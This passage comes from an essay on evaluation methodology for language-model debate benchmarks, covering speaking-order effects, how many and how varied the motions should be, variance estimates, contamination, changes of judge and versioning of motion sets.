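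Discussions without a judge can also favour early speakers. *When Order Matters* (2026) reports that a strong model had more influence on a group's majority answer when it spoke first than when it spoke last. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), three agents discussed political topics in all six possible orders. Early on, all the agents' attitudes were further to the right when the Republican agent opened and further to the left when the Democrat opened, but the difference had mostly gone by the closing remarks. The order effect need not be the same in judged and unjudged formats, because an early speaker in a group can influence what everyone else says, whereas the last speaker before a judge can make a point that nobody answers.

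None of these experiments gives a clean estimate of *c* for a current model judging contested motions. An experimenter could get one by having a model debate itself, with PRO speaking last in half the debates. Detecting an effect as small as GPT-4's would take roughly 800 debates, or more if the motions are lopsided. The debates can cover many motions, because the experimenter can estimate an average order effect over the whole set.

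### Separating order from side

The most direct remedy is to vary the speaking order independently of the side. Each motion then needs four debates instead of two, so that each model argues each side once as opener and once as closer. Kenton and colleagues found that randomising the order of the answers was enough for measuring accuracy, and that running both orders reduced the variance only slightly. Random imbalances mostly even out over many debates, but with a short list of motions it is safer to have each model open exactly half of its debates on each side.

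Opening can be awkward for CON, because it has to attack a proposal that PRO hasn't explained yet. A motion that names the actor, the action and the comparison reduces this problem. Alternatively, PRO can open every debate, with the order of the closing speeches reversed in half of them. PRO still introduces its proposal, and each side gets the last word equally often.

In three rounds of sequential debate, the second speaker can answer three speeches and the first only two. Simultaneous turns remove the extra reply, so each side can answer two. The judge still has to read one side first, but the experimenter can swap the speeches and get a second verdict without running a new debate. Swapping the speeches of a sequential debate would put replies before the arguments they answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* uses simultaneous turns for debates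 between copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with the order of each round's speeches swapped, to avoid favouring the second speaker.

Simultaneous speeches reduce direct argument. Neither side can answer the other's final speech, and CON writes its opening without knowing how PRO interprets the motion. Making only the openings simultaneous keeps more of the exchange, but one side still speaks last. The format may also change which skills count. Carro and colleagues gave GPT-4o an Elo rating of −60 in sequential debates and −35 in simultaneous ones, while Gemini 2.0 Flash went from −54 to −88, reversing their order. The two formats also assigned sides differently, which may explain part of the change. For ranking debaters on contested motions, varying who speaks first seems preferable to simultaneous speeches, because a debate is largely supposed to test how well debaters answer an opponent.

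The remaining option is to estimate the order effect along with everything else:

log-odds that A, as PRO, beats B = skill of A − skill of B + side advantage + order term

The order term is *c* if PRO speaks last and −*c* if CON does. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues fitted a simpler model of this kind and estimated 0.45 for the side that spoke first and 0.37 for a side that used one of the rhetorical tricks, although the first figure also includes whatever advantage the first speaker's case had in those four stories. The speaking order still has to vary, because if CON always speaks last, the data contain only *s* − *c*, and no calculation can separate the two.

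Estimating a side advantage for every motion is also risky when there is little data on each. If two models debate each motion once from each side, an ordinary maximum-likelihood fit tends to estimate the skill gap at twice its true size, even with a long list of motions. This happens because the fit assigns an extreme side advantage to every motion where the same side won both debates, and treats every motion where the same model won both as perfectly balanced. Including more models helps, as does a method that pulls extreme side advantages towards the average.

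With only two models, the experimenter can estimate the skill gap *d* from the sweeps alone. The odds that a sweep is A's are e^(2*d*), so the estimate is half the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's sweeps to B's. In Moniri and colleagues' debates, GPT-4 swept 14 topics and GPT-3.5 swept one, which gives a gap of about 1.3. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 3.2, so the 25 topics are good evidence that GPT-4 was the better debater, but the size of its lead is very uncertain.

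## How many motions are needed, and how varied should they be?

GPT-4 won 38 of its 50 debates with GPT-3.5 on Moniri and colleagues' 25 topics. If all 50 debates had been about the penny, side 2 would probably have won nearly every time, and the models would have looked equal. If they had all been about whether a college education is worth it, GPT-4 might have won almost all of them.

Debates on the same motion share facts, obvious arguments and the judge's leanings, so they tend to turn out alike. After the first few debates on a motion about the penny, for example, another one adds good evidence about that motion but almost none about debating in general.

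### Spreading debates over motions

Suppose a debate scores 1 if model A wins and 0 if it loses. A's true win rate differs from motion to motion, and the standard deviation of those win rates is the between-motion spread. Single results also vary around the win rate for their own motion, and the standard deviation of that variation is the within-motion spread. If an experimenter draws *M* motions at random from a large supply and runs *k* independent debates on each, then:

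variance of A's average score = (between-motion spread)² / *M* + (within-motion spread)² / (*M* × *k*)

The square root of this variance is the standard error, which measures how far A's average typically falls from the average it would get over the whole supply. The table below uses invented spreads of 0.3 between motions and 0.4 within them.

| Design | Between-motion part | Within-motion part | Standard error |
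|---|---|---|---|
| 6 motions, 10 debates each | 0.0150 | 0.0027 | 0.13 |
| 60 motions, 1 debate each | 0.0015 | 0.0027 | 0.065 |
| 6 motions, 1,000 debates each | 0.0150 | 0.00003 | 0.12 |

Sixty debates give an estimate about twice as precise when spread over 60 motions as when spread over 6. Running 6,000 debates on the same 6 motions hardly helps, because extra debates reduce only the error from variation within each motion. Six motions are also too few to estimate well how much results vary between motions. With that uncertainty included, the 95% confidence interval is about ±34 percentage points for ten debates on each of 6 motions, and ±13 points for one debate on each of 60.

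Treating the sixty results as independent would give a standard error of 0.065 for both designs, half the true figure for the six-motion design. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) connects such mistakes in claims about GPT-4 to a fallacy Clark described in 1973, that of assuming a result from a particular selection of words holds for the whole language. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns psychologists against the similar error of counting many outputs of one model as if they came from many participants.

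The usual remedy is a clustered standard error, which accounts for correlation among related results. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates it for several tests of language models. One of them, MGSM, consists of 250 school maths problems, each in ten languages. Treating all 2,500 answers as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 percentage points, while clustering them by problem gave 1.62. The 2,500 answers therefore gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered error was three times the unclustered one. The Python library *evalci* (2026) does these calculations.

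The simplest way to estimate the standard error for debates is to give each motion one score, then divide the standard deviation of those scores by the square root of the number of motions. Across 25 topics, GPT-4 scored 1 on 14, 0.5 on ten and 0 on one, for an average of 76%. The standard deviation is 0.29 and the standard error is 0.059, so the margin of error is about 12 points either way (two standard errors) for topics like these.

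Clustering makes little difference here because the models swapped sides, which cancels most of the variation from side advantage. The remaining variation between motions comes mostly from a model being better at some motions than at others.

### When repeating a motion is worthwhile

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured both parts of the variance for 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem under each of two prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. With the invented spreads above, unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by 40%.

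*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Sida Wang, 2025) finds that when two models answer the same questions, the difference between their scores usually varies more because of randomness in the answers than because of the choice of questions, so averaging repeated answers helps a lot. This is compatible with Zhou and colleagues' apparently opposite result, which was for individual scores. A hard programming problem lowers both models' scores, so subtracting one score from the other removes much of its effect. A side-swapped pair of debates does something similar with the side advantage, so repeats may help more in debate experiments than they did for Zhou and colleagues. A pilot with two or three side-swapped pairs per motion would give a rough estimate of how much results vary between repeats and between motions.

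The best number of repeats also depends on what a motion costs. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the number that makes the average most precise on a fixed budget. In the terms used here, it is:

best *k* = (within-motion spread / between-motion spread) × √(cost of a motion / cost of a debate)

If new motions take no work to add, each should get one debate, or one side-swapped pair. If the setters screen each motion with 200 self-debates, adding a motion takes 200 times as much compute as running one debate, and the best *k* with the invented spreads is about 19. If ten models debate one another on the same motions, the 45 pairings share the screening, and the best *k* for each pairing falls to about 3.

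Adding motions doesn't remove an error that is the same on every motion, such as a judge's preference for one model's style. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) shows how serious such errors can be when a model judge scores one answer at a time. On MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, a single judge never reached the conventional reliability of 0.8, however many questions were used. At that level, 80% of the variance in scores reflects real differences between the systems. The problem nearly disappeared when judges chose the better of two answers, though a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. This is encouraging for debates, where the judge also picks a winner, but Anand's judges compared separate answers rather than speeches that reply to each other.

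### What makes a set varied

The variance formula assumes that the motions are drawn at random from a larger pool, and the result applies only to that pool. Sixty motions that propose bans can give a precise score for debating bans. Adding other kinds of motion will probably make scores vary more from motion to motion and widen the confidence interval, but the score will then apply to more of what people debate.

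A set can vary in at least five ways, and an experimenter can measure each of them.

| Dimension | What to record for each motion |
|---|---|
| Subject area | A label such as health, education or defence |
| Type of claim | Fact ("Remote work has made cities poorer"), value ("Privacy matters more than convenience") or policy ("Cities should ban private cars from their centres") |
| Region and language | The countries whose laws or events the motion assumes, and the language of the debate |
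| Familiarity | The average knowledge rating in a survey, or how many of the main arguments a model can list before the debate |
| Direction of change | Whether PRO would alter current law or practice, in a named place and year |

The effective number of types, a measure from ecology, describes a motion set's variety better than a count of its types because it accounts for balance. It is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each type's share of the motions. A set with 18 policy motions and 2 value motions contains two types, but its effective number is 1/(0.9² + 0.1²), or about 1.2. With ten motions of each type, it would be 2.

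Subject area is the easiest dimension to label, and published lists often include it, as Wang and colleagues' list of 13 motions does, but it may not be the most important. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that 72.2% of the variation in results on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, came from differences between questions within the same subject category, and 7.7% from differences between categories. If debates are similar, four motions on health may differ from one another almost as much as they differ from motions on defence. That is a reason to use several motions per subject, and to be cautious about claiming that a model is strong on health because it won on two health motions.

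Translating a motion adds variety in language but doesn't create a new motion. The MGSM figures show how much the answers to different translations of the same problem can have in common. In *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?*, Lai (2026) therefore resamples whole motions, with all their language versions, when calculating confidence intervals.

Careful selection can remove variety. Jiang and colleagues' filters suited an experiment with members of the public, but left few unfamiliar subjects and probably few claims of fact. A ranking of debaters based on such a list would apply mainly to familiar controversies.

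When varying motions, it is easy to overlook whether PRO defends change or the status quo. *Same Contacts, Different Rooms* (2026), which studies how meeting formats affect influence within groups of language models, uses 14 motions on subjects as different as women in combat, school uniforms, marriage, space exploration and journalism. All 14 are policy claims that somebody should prohibit, abandon, abolish, subsidise, ban, adopt, legalise or fight for something, so PRO nearly always defends change.

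If CON won 60% of debates on this list, the experimenter couldn't tell whether the judge preferred the status quo or the side opposing the motion. Rewording half the motions, for instance as "Schools should keep uniforms", would separate the two. Whether a motion proposes a change also depends on the country. Abolishing capital punishment would be a change in Japan, but France has already done it.

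### Near-duplicates and recurring arguments

Long lists often contain motions that are nearly the same. *Tailored Truths* (2025), a study of how well language models persuade people, includes "Anti-aging therapies should be restricted due to ethical concerns" and "Anti-aging therapies should be made available even if expensive". A third statement is also about lifespan extension, and two more take opposite positions on genetically engineering unborn babies.

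In that study, models moved people's opinions by an average of 0.96 points on an agreement scale when they argued for a statement and 0.63 points when they argued against it. Supporting a statement may be an advantage in itself, or the list may contain statements that are easy to support. Comparing the results for opposite statements on the same subject would help to show which explanation is right. When counting motions, however, such a pair is closer to one motion than to two.

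An experimenter can look for near-duplicate motions with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is close to 1 when the texts are very alike. Sixty motions make 1,770 pairs, which a computer can quickly rank by similarity so that a person can read the most similar ones.

Reading the pairs matters because similarity scores are unreliable for individual pairs. Lai used three embedding models to measure how often speakers in a debate returned to earlier arguments. The scores agreed only weakly with human labels for individual pairs of arguments, although the highest-scoring pairs did contain more real repetition. For four of the five languages that Lai compared with English, the models gave conflicting results on whether debates were more or less repetitive than in English.

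Motions with little text in common can also call for the same argument. *Argument Invention from First Principles* (Bilu, Gera and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the black market. A debater who has prepared the argument that prohibition drives a trade underground, where it is more dangerous and attracts criminals, can use it both to support legalising organ trade and to oppose banning pornography.

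Bilu and colleagues drew up 37 classes of recurring arguments, each with a claim for either side, and matched them to 689 motions. At least one class fitted 87% of the motions, and the average motion fitted about two. The two largest classes, "Fixable" and "Conservatism", each covered nearly a third. A setter could therefore choose dozens of motions on different subjects and still be asking whether to reform an institution or get rid of it. The ranking would then depend heavily on how well each model argues that one question.

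The researchers also checked whether speakers use these arguments. Annotators found at least one of the expected claims in 87% of 184 recorded speeches, though speakers usually implied the claims rather than stating them. Leaving out the three most general classes reduced this to 62%. The classes are therefore a rough guide to what debaters will argue. Extracting the main arguments from a few trial debates on each motion and comparing them across motions would be a closer check.

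Like repeated debates, similar motions provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated motions. If 60 motions fall into 12 groups of five, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of motions is 60 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or 20.

### How the number depends on the claim

An experimenter who wants to show that the penny motion favours CON with a particular judge needs only that one motion, but perhaps 200 debates on it. An experimenter who wants to rank two models on a fixed list of motions, and claims nothing about other motions, can drop the between-motion part of the variance. In the illustrative example, 60 debates then give a standard error of 0.052 whether the list has 6 motions or 60. Sida Wang compares this case to a driving test whose questions are published in advance.

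An intermediate case is a claim about the average over a whole bank of *N* motions, based on *M* motions drawn from it at random. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) gives a correction for this case, which multiplies the between-motion part of the variance by 1 − *M*/*N*. With one debate on each of 60 motions from a bank of 100, the correction lowers the standard error from 0.065 to 0.057.

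Showing that one model is the better debater in general takes the most motions. The next table adapts Miller's sample-size formula to the same invented spreads. It gives the number of motions needed for an 80% chance of showing, at the 5% significance level, that A's win rate differs from 50%.

| A's true win rate | 1 debate per motion | 10 debates per motion | Unlimited debates per motion |
|---|---|---|---|
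| 55% | 784 | 333 | 283 |
| 60% | 196 | 84 | 71 |
| 70% | 49 | 21 | 18 |

The last column is a minimum that repetition cannot reduce. Side-swapping should lower all these figures if most of the spread between motions comes from side advantage.

Some findings need far fewer motions. Prasad and Nguyen (2025) used six in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* to test whether ten models could judge their own chances of winning. They adapted the motions from the World Schools Debating Championships, rewriting them to give both sides explicit burdens of proof. In one, PRO has to defend recall elections for US state governors, triggered by a petition from 20% of registered voters within 90 days, and CON has to defend removal only through impeachment by the state legislature.

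Each debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a final speech, and both models wrote each round's speeches at the same time. After every speech, each model stated its chance of winning, from 0 to 100. The researchers ran 60 debates between different models, then 60 self-debates in each of three versions.

| Version | Average after opening | Average after final speech | Debates that ended with both sides above 75% |
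|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Self-debate, told that the opponent is an identical copy | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Self-debate, also told that the chance of winning is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Self-debate with estimates shown to both sides | 63.5% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

Both debaters can reasonably believe they have a better than 75% chance of winning, just as two card players with strong hands can each expect to win. Prasad and Nguyen call it logically impossible for both sides to have such a chance, but that is true only of their actual chances, not of their beliefs. The average estimates are more convincing evidence of miscalibration. Every debate has two debaters and one winner, so well-calibrated estimates must average 50% over many debates. This holds even on lopsided motions. If CON has a 70% chance of winning, good estimates are 30% for PRO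 and 70% for CON, which average 50%.

The small number of motions doesn't undermine this result either. The significance test treats the 120 opening estimates in debates between different models as independent, although they come from only six motions. But even if all the variation in those estimates came from differences between motions, the standard error would be only about 3.5 points, and the average is 23 points above 50%. However, six motions can't show how large the overconfidence would be on other motions, such as one where one side plainly has the harder case.

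A ranking of the ten models based on the same debates would be unreliable. Prasad and Nguyen had a jury of six AI judges, two copies each of three models, decide the 60 debates between different models. CON won 43 of them despite the explicit burdens of proof, and the jury was unanimous in only 23. The researchers therefore don't rely on the verdicts.

Even with better judges, each model took part in too few debates to estimate its win rate precisely: 11 to 13, or about two per motion. With the invented spreads, a model that won half of its debates could have a true win rate anywhere from about 7% to 93%. The motions are also less varied than their subjects suggest. They cover television news, state governors, space, professors, carbon trading and social media companies, but all six are about what an institution or profession should do. Four propose a new rule, and none is a claim of fact.

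## How does a fixed set support comparisons across models and over time?

A fixed set lets an experimenter compare models that have never debated each other. Suppose models A and B each debate the same reference model a thousand times on each of five motions, arguing each side half the time, with the same judge. The win rates below are invented.

| Motion | A's win rate | B's win rate | Difference |
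|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 70% | 10 |
| 2 | 35% | 30% | 5 |
| 3 | 60% | 45% | 15 |
| 4 | 50% | 45% | 5 |
| 5 | 75% | 60% | 15 |
| Average | 60% | 50% | 10 |

The reference model is evidently good at motion 2 and bad at motion 1, which affects A and B about equally. Subtracting one win rate from the other on each motion removes this shared effect. The differences range only from 5 to 15 points, so the standard error of A's 10-point lead is 2.2 points. If A and B had debated separate random samples of motions with the same spread of win rates, the standard error would be 10.7 points, and the lead could easily be due to chance.

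The general formula for *M* shared motions is:

variance of the lead = (variance of A's win rates + variance of B's − 2 × covariance) / *M*

If the two models' win rates vary equally across motions and have a correlation of *r*, sharing the motions multiplies the variance of the difference between them by 1 − *r*. The correlation in the table is 0.97, which is far higher than anyone should expect. But even a correlation of 0.5 halves the variance, as doubling the number of motions would.

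Subtracting one model's score from another's removes only the effects that the motions have on both scores equally. If one model is unusually good at economic motions, its lead will still depend on how many of those are in the set.

When two models debate each other, swapping sides cancels any advantage the motion gives to one side. A fixed list of motions helps when comparing results from different pairings. Moniri and colleagues gave every pair of models the same 25 topics, and a model won a topic only if it won from both sides. GPT-4 won 21 topics against Llama-2-70b and 13 against its successor, Llama-3-70b, and lost none to either. Since the topics were the same, easier topics can't explain why Llama-3-70b did better.

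The rule is strict, though, and just over half of the topics in the 36 pairings ended in a draw. Llama-2-70b and Mixtral-8x7B drew on 22 of 25 topics, so their 2–1 result is almost no evidence of which model is better.

### What goes wrong with a new motion for every debate

*Debate Championship for LLMs* (2024), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes a tournament without shared motions. Each pair of the five models debated twice, once before each of two judge models, for a total of 20 debates. A program picked each debate's motion at random from a pool of 1,000. One model wrote a short essay for the motion, the other wrote one against it, and the judge chose a winner. The models never swapped sides.

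Phi-3.5-mini came first with five wins, and three other models, including the much larger Qwen2.5-72B, had four each. The five models shared 20 wins, so at least one had to win five or more unless they all won exactly four. If coin tosses had decided the tournament, the winner would nearly always have had at least five wins.

The motions ranged from whether handmade gifts are better than branded ones to whether the West should fund a coup in Myanmar. On a motion about denying cures to terminally ill patients, the judge chose CON because PRO hadn't made a coherent or convincing case. PRO may have argued badly, or there may be no convincing case to make. We can't tell which because no other model argued PRO on that motion.

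In the log-odds model, each debate measures the skill gap plus the side advantage of a motion that appears nowhere else. Random motions can still work over hundreds of debates with randomly assigned sides, because the side advantages average out. But this tournament had only eight debates per model, and the sides weren't random. The published code assigns PRO to whichever model comes earlier in a list, so the first model argued PRO in all eight of its debates and the last argued CON in all eight. One judge chose PRO in seven debates out of ten. If PRO had a general advantage, running more debates with the same code would have reduced the random error in the ranking but not the bias toward models earlier in the list.

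The two judges can't be compared either. The other judge chose PRO in five of its ten debates, but it read different essays on different motions.

### A complete grid

Lai's study of repetition, by contrast, runs every motion under every condition. Models debate 71 motions from the 2023 to 2026 world championships in each of six languages (English, Arabic, Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese), for a total of 426 debates. Each debate has two speakers a side and eight speeches: two openings, two rebuttals, two speeches in the style of a cross-examination and two closings. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3 each take one role.

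For each motion, every model keeps the same role in all six languages. If GPT-5.5 opens for PRO in English, it also opens for PRO in Chinese. The English and Chinese debates on a motion therefore have the same subject, speaking order and models, and differ mainly in language.

The question is whether speakers return to old arguments more in some languages than in others. A language model first splits each speech into up to four arguments. An embedding model then compares each argument with everything from earlier speeches in the same debate, and Lai scores the speech as follows:

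repetition score = average, over the speech's arguments, of the highest cosine similarity to any earlier argument

A debate's score is the average of its speeches' scores. Lai subtracts the English score from the other language's score on the same motion, then averages these differences over the 71 motions. Each of the three columns gives the results for one embedding model.

| Language compared with English | BGE-M3 | multilingual-E5 | LaBSE |
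|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | −0.025 | +0.039 | +0.029 |
| Spanish | −0.022 | +0.026 | +0.058 |
| French | −0.018 | +0.027 | +0.065 |
| Russian | −0.010 | +0.021 | +0.083 |
| Chinese | +0.047 | +0.053 | +0.047 |

All 15 differences are statistically significant, including the ones that contradict each other. Pairing the debates by motion removes most of the noise from the choice of motions, but it does not reduce bias in the embedding models.

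Only the Chinese result holds under all three. Under BGE-M3, it also appears for each of the four debaters, from +0.034 for GPT-5.5 to +0.061 for Mistral Large 3. The most repetitive fifth of the pooled arguments included 11.2% of the English arguments and 28.8% of the Chinese ones.

The grid doesn't hold translation constant. Google Translate produced the translated motions, and after automatic checks and manual corrections, 20 of the 71 still had a possible problem in at least one language. Leaving out those 20 only reduces the Chinese gap from 0.0469 to 0.0454. Translating the speeches has a much larger effect. When Lai translated Chinese debates on 30 motions into English and scored them again, the gap fell to 0.009. It was 0.014 when the English debates also went through a round trip of translation. Most of the original gap therefore seems to come from how embedding models represent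 Chinese text, and a smaller part from what the models argued.

The same grid can test a change of instructions. Lai reran all 426 debates, telling each speaker to add at least one new argument, example, mechanism, affected group or trade-off. Repetition fell in every language under every embedding model. The Chinese gap did not shrink significantly, and under BGE-M3 it rose from 0.047 to 0.049. Because both runs used the same motions and roles, a different mix of subjects can't explain either result.

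This design is much less suited to ranking the four models. Repetition rises as a debate goes on, since there are more earlier arguments to return to, and the second speakers on each side speak only in the second half. A model's average therefore depends partly on which roles it had. To rank the models, an experimenter would have to rotate them through the roles on every motion, which takes at least four times as many debates.

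The grid also does not support claims about single motions. Lai ran ten of the motions three times in English and Chinese. The average gap was 0.060, 0.043 and 0.054 in the three runs, but the gaps on individual motions changed substantially between runs. One debate per motion and language is enough to estimate an average over 71 motions, but a list of the motions with the largest gaps would mostly reflect chance.

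### A long list with few debates per topic

The LLM Debate Benchmark, a public ranking, has a fixed list of topics but doesn't run every model on all of them. Its June 2026 snapshot has 683 topics and rates 35 models using 1,569 pairs of debates, in which the two models debate a topic and then swap sides. These debates cover 678 of the topics.

That is about 2.3 pairs, or fewer than five debates, per topic. Even with five debates on a fair motion, the same side would win all of them one time in 16, so the data can't show whether any single topic is balanced. Each model has taken part in about 90 pairs. If the benchmark spread these at random over the topics, two models would have only about 12 topics in common, usually against different opponents. The motion-by-motion subtraction is therefore barely possible, and the ranking has to rely on side-swapping and on a rating model that links A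 to B through their shared opponents.

This is a reasonable way to use 1,569 pairs to support a claim about debating in general, but the results can't show which topics are worth keeping. Using the same number of pairs on 60 topics would give 52 debates per topic, roughly enough to detect a motion on which PRO wins 70% of debates between equally skilled debaters.

With 35 models, having every model debate every other on every topic is impractical. There are 595 possible pairings, and having each debate just 25 topics from both sides would take 14,875 side-swapped pairs of debates. A shared core of topics is a compromise that needs fewer debates. If 34 of the models each debated the remaining one on the same 30 topics, that would take 1,020 side-swapped pairs and make all 34 directly comparable. The other topics could still provide breadth.

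Agreement among the benchmark's judges is 0.58 for all verdicts and 0.85 for decisive verdicts alone. This suggests that they disagree more about whether a side clearly won than about which side won.

### Adding a model later

A fixed set also lets evaluators store old debates and run only the new ones when they add a model. *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* does this with 50 exam questions instead of contested motions. PRO defends the official answer, and CON defends an alternative of its own. Eleven models debated every question against every opponent from both sides, which took 5,500 debates. Adding a twelfth model would take 1,100 more.

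The paper proposes ranking a new model without testing it against every other model. In its results, each model beat all those ranked below it, with one marginal exception, a cycle among three models. A new model could therefore be placed by binary search, starting against a model in the middle of the ranking and moving up after a win or down after a loss. Four opponents, or 400 debates, would usually be enough to place it among eleven.

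This works well when the models are far apart in strength. But a newcomer with a true win rate of 55% against an opponent will fail to win a majority of 100 debates nearly one time in five, and one such result early in the search can place it several ranks too low. It would be sensible to have it also debate the models just above and below its final position.

Adding a model can change the scores of the models already being compared. When *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* added one, DeepSeek V3's Bradley–Terry score rose from 1,963 to 1,981, while its TrueSkill score fell from 492.0 to 489.4. The paper chose TrueSkill, which also tracks how uncertain each rating is, partly for its stability.

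The two methods use different scales, so the comparison is less informative than it seems. A Bradley–Terry score is also meaningful only relative to other scores, since adding 18 points to every model's score leaves all the predictions unchanged. The important question is whether the gaps between the old models have changed. Fixing one reference model's score at, for example, 1,500 stops the whole scale from drifting, and any remaining change is worth investigating.

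### How a set ages

The facts behind a motion can change while its wording stays the same, and the debate changes with them. The US Mint stopped making pennies for circulation in November 2025. The motion "The penny should stay in circulation" still makes sense, because billions of pennies remain, but CON has lost its best argument, the cost of minting, since withdrawing the coins would no longer save that money. This has presumably improved PRO's chances. A model whose training ended in 2024 may still argue from the cost of minting, and whether its opponent or the judge notices the mistake depends on when their own training ended. Comparing results from 2024 and 2026 on this motion would mix differences in the models' skill with a change in the facts.

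Models' opinions can also shift in the same direction over time. If the debaters and the judge disagree about a wealth tax when the setter picks the motion, but later models nearly all support one, PRO gains an advantage that could not have been detected in the first tests. It is unclear how fast this happens, but it is easy to monitor by asking each new model for its prior stance before it joins the ranking.

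Published motions end up in training data. Moniri and colleagues gave this as a main weakness of fixed benchmarks, but they printed their own 25 topics in their paper. For contested motions, exposure to the wording probably matters least, because a model will have read about school uniforms whether or not it has seen the list. Stored transcripts with verdicts are more dangerous because they show which arguments won in front of a particular judge.

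The best-known evidence on contamination comes from exam questions. *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* reports that training Llama 3.1 8B on the 50 test questions raised its accuracy on them from 50% to 82% but did not improve its debating. The retrained model won 46% of its debates against the original. Against DeepSeek V3, it won 16%, compared with 17% for the original.

| Against DeepSeek V3 | Original | After training on the questions |
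|---|---|---|
| Defending the official answer | 22% | 26% |
| Arguing for another answer | 12% | 6% |
| Overall | 17% | 16% |

The experiment shows that 16 more correct answers out of 50 brought no visible benefit in debates, but it does not establish the paper's conclusion that the training made the model a worse debater. With 50 questions and two sides, each overall figure is based on 100 debates, so the drop from 17% to 16% is one debate, and the drop from 12% to 6% is three. The 95% confidence interval for the 46% runs from about 36% to 56%, which includes no change.

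That is partly because of the format. PRO is given the official answer anyway, so a model that has memorised it gains little. CON has to argue against the answer, which may be harder for a model that has just learned to give it. A contested motion has no answer to memorise, so a contaminated model would probably have memorised ready-made speeches instead. A closer test would train a model on the transcripts for half the motions in a set, then check whether it improves more on those motions than on the rest.

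Even a set that hasn't leaked becomes less useful as the best models get closer in skill. TechCentral's *AI Barometer* (2026), a news site's survey of public rankings, found the top ten models within roughly 30 Elo points of one another in early July on Arena, the successor to Chatbot Arena. Arena's ratings come from votes on chat answers, so gaps in debating skill may be larger or smaller. If a debating gap were 30 points, the better model would win 54% of debates between the two on balanced motions. An experimenter would need about 1,050 independent debates to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, but a 60-motion set with one side-swapped pair per motion provides only 120 debates.

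*Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* argues that debate has a theoretically unlimited range, because a model has to beat opponents that keep improving. This is true of the scale, but a particular set of motions may still have a ceiling. If two models both find the best case on each side of a simple motion, the result depends on the motion and the judge, much as good players of noughts and crosses always draw. In the formula with a weight for each motion, that motion's weight falls towards zero, and the remedy is to find motions with more depth.

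### When the judge has to change

The judge is as much a part of the test as the motions, and it usually has to be replaced sooner because companies withdraw old models. Moniri and colleagues repeated Llama-2-13b's debates, using Llama-3-70b as the judge instead of GPT-4. The overall winner stayed the same against seven of the eight opponents, but against Mixtral-8x7B, Llama-2-13b went from losing 0–5 to winning 8–4.

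Changing the judge can change the gaps between models' win counts even when the ranking stays the same. In another part of *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need*, seven judges each decided a tournament between the same four debaters, and six of them produced the same order. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the best debater won 233 of its 300 debates and the worst won 61. With Llama 3.1 8B, they won 167 and 127. If the judge changed from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o mini between two tests, the best debater could appear to have improved greatly even though the model was the same.

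The seventh judge, Mistral 7B, often failed to give its verdict in the required format, and the program counted each failure as a win for PRO. Since all four models argued PRO equally often, each finished with between 149 and 151 wins. An experimenter who looked only at these totals might conclude that the debaters were equally good. Recording failed verdicts separately would help avoid this mistake.

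### Version numbers and withheld motions

The easiest precaution is to give the set a version number and change it whenever a motion, a context note, the instructions or the judge changes. The version number should also cover the exact models used. Lai reached Mistral Large 3 through an address that always leads to Mistral's latest large model, and recorded which model that was on 30 April 2026. Someone using the same address a year later could test a different model under the same name.

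A versioned set also needs a rule for removing motions. An experimenter who drops motions after seeing the results can easily drop those that gave inconvenient results. Lai kept the motions with doubtful translations in the main analysis and separately reported the results without them. The setter of a long-lasting set could decide in advance to remove a motion from the next version if the law it concerns has changed or if one side has won more than, say, 80% of self-debates on it.

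A version number takes almost no effort to add, and it prevents false comparisons by warning readers that two scores come from different tests. It doesn't make those scores comparable.

Keeping some motions secret helps detect contamination. If a model does much better on the public motions than on the withheld ones, and older models don't, it has probably trained on the public ones. The check is weak with small sets. With 60 public and 20 withheld motions, one debate on each, and the same invented spreads as before (0.3 between motions and 0.4 within them), the standard error of the difference is 13 percentage points. Contamination would have to widen the gap by about 36 points for the experimenter to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With ten debates per motion, that falls to about 24 points.

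Secrecy has other drawbacks. Outsiders can't check whether the withheld motions are fair. And a company that runs a model on its own servers receives every motion the experimenter sends, so a withheld motion is less secret after its first use. One solution is to publish each batch when retiring it and replace it with a new one.

### Linking versions and rerunning old models

The setter can replace some motions and still compare results across versions by keeping the others in both. Examination boards do this when they reuse a few old questions in a new paper. Suppose last year's best model won 52% of its debates with a reference model on version 1, and this year's best wins 61% on version 2. On the 20 motions that appear in both, the figures are 50% and 56%. The fair estimate of progress is then 6 points, and the other 3 probably arise because the reference model is easier to beat on version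 2's motions.

Twenty shared motions leave a lot of uncertainty. If the difference between the two models varies from motion to motion with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error is 4.5 points, and a gain of 6 points could still be luck. Chaining two such comparisons across successive versions raises the standard error to about 6.3 points, so with small sets the error can become too large to measure progress within a few years.

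The shared motions are also the oldest in the new version, so they are the most likely to have leaked or become outdated. A setter can look for this by comparing the new model's gains across them. If it gains about 5 points on each of 18 shared motions and 40 on each of the other two, those two need checking before they are used to link the two versions.

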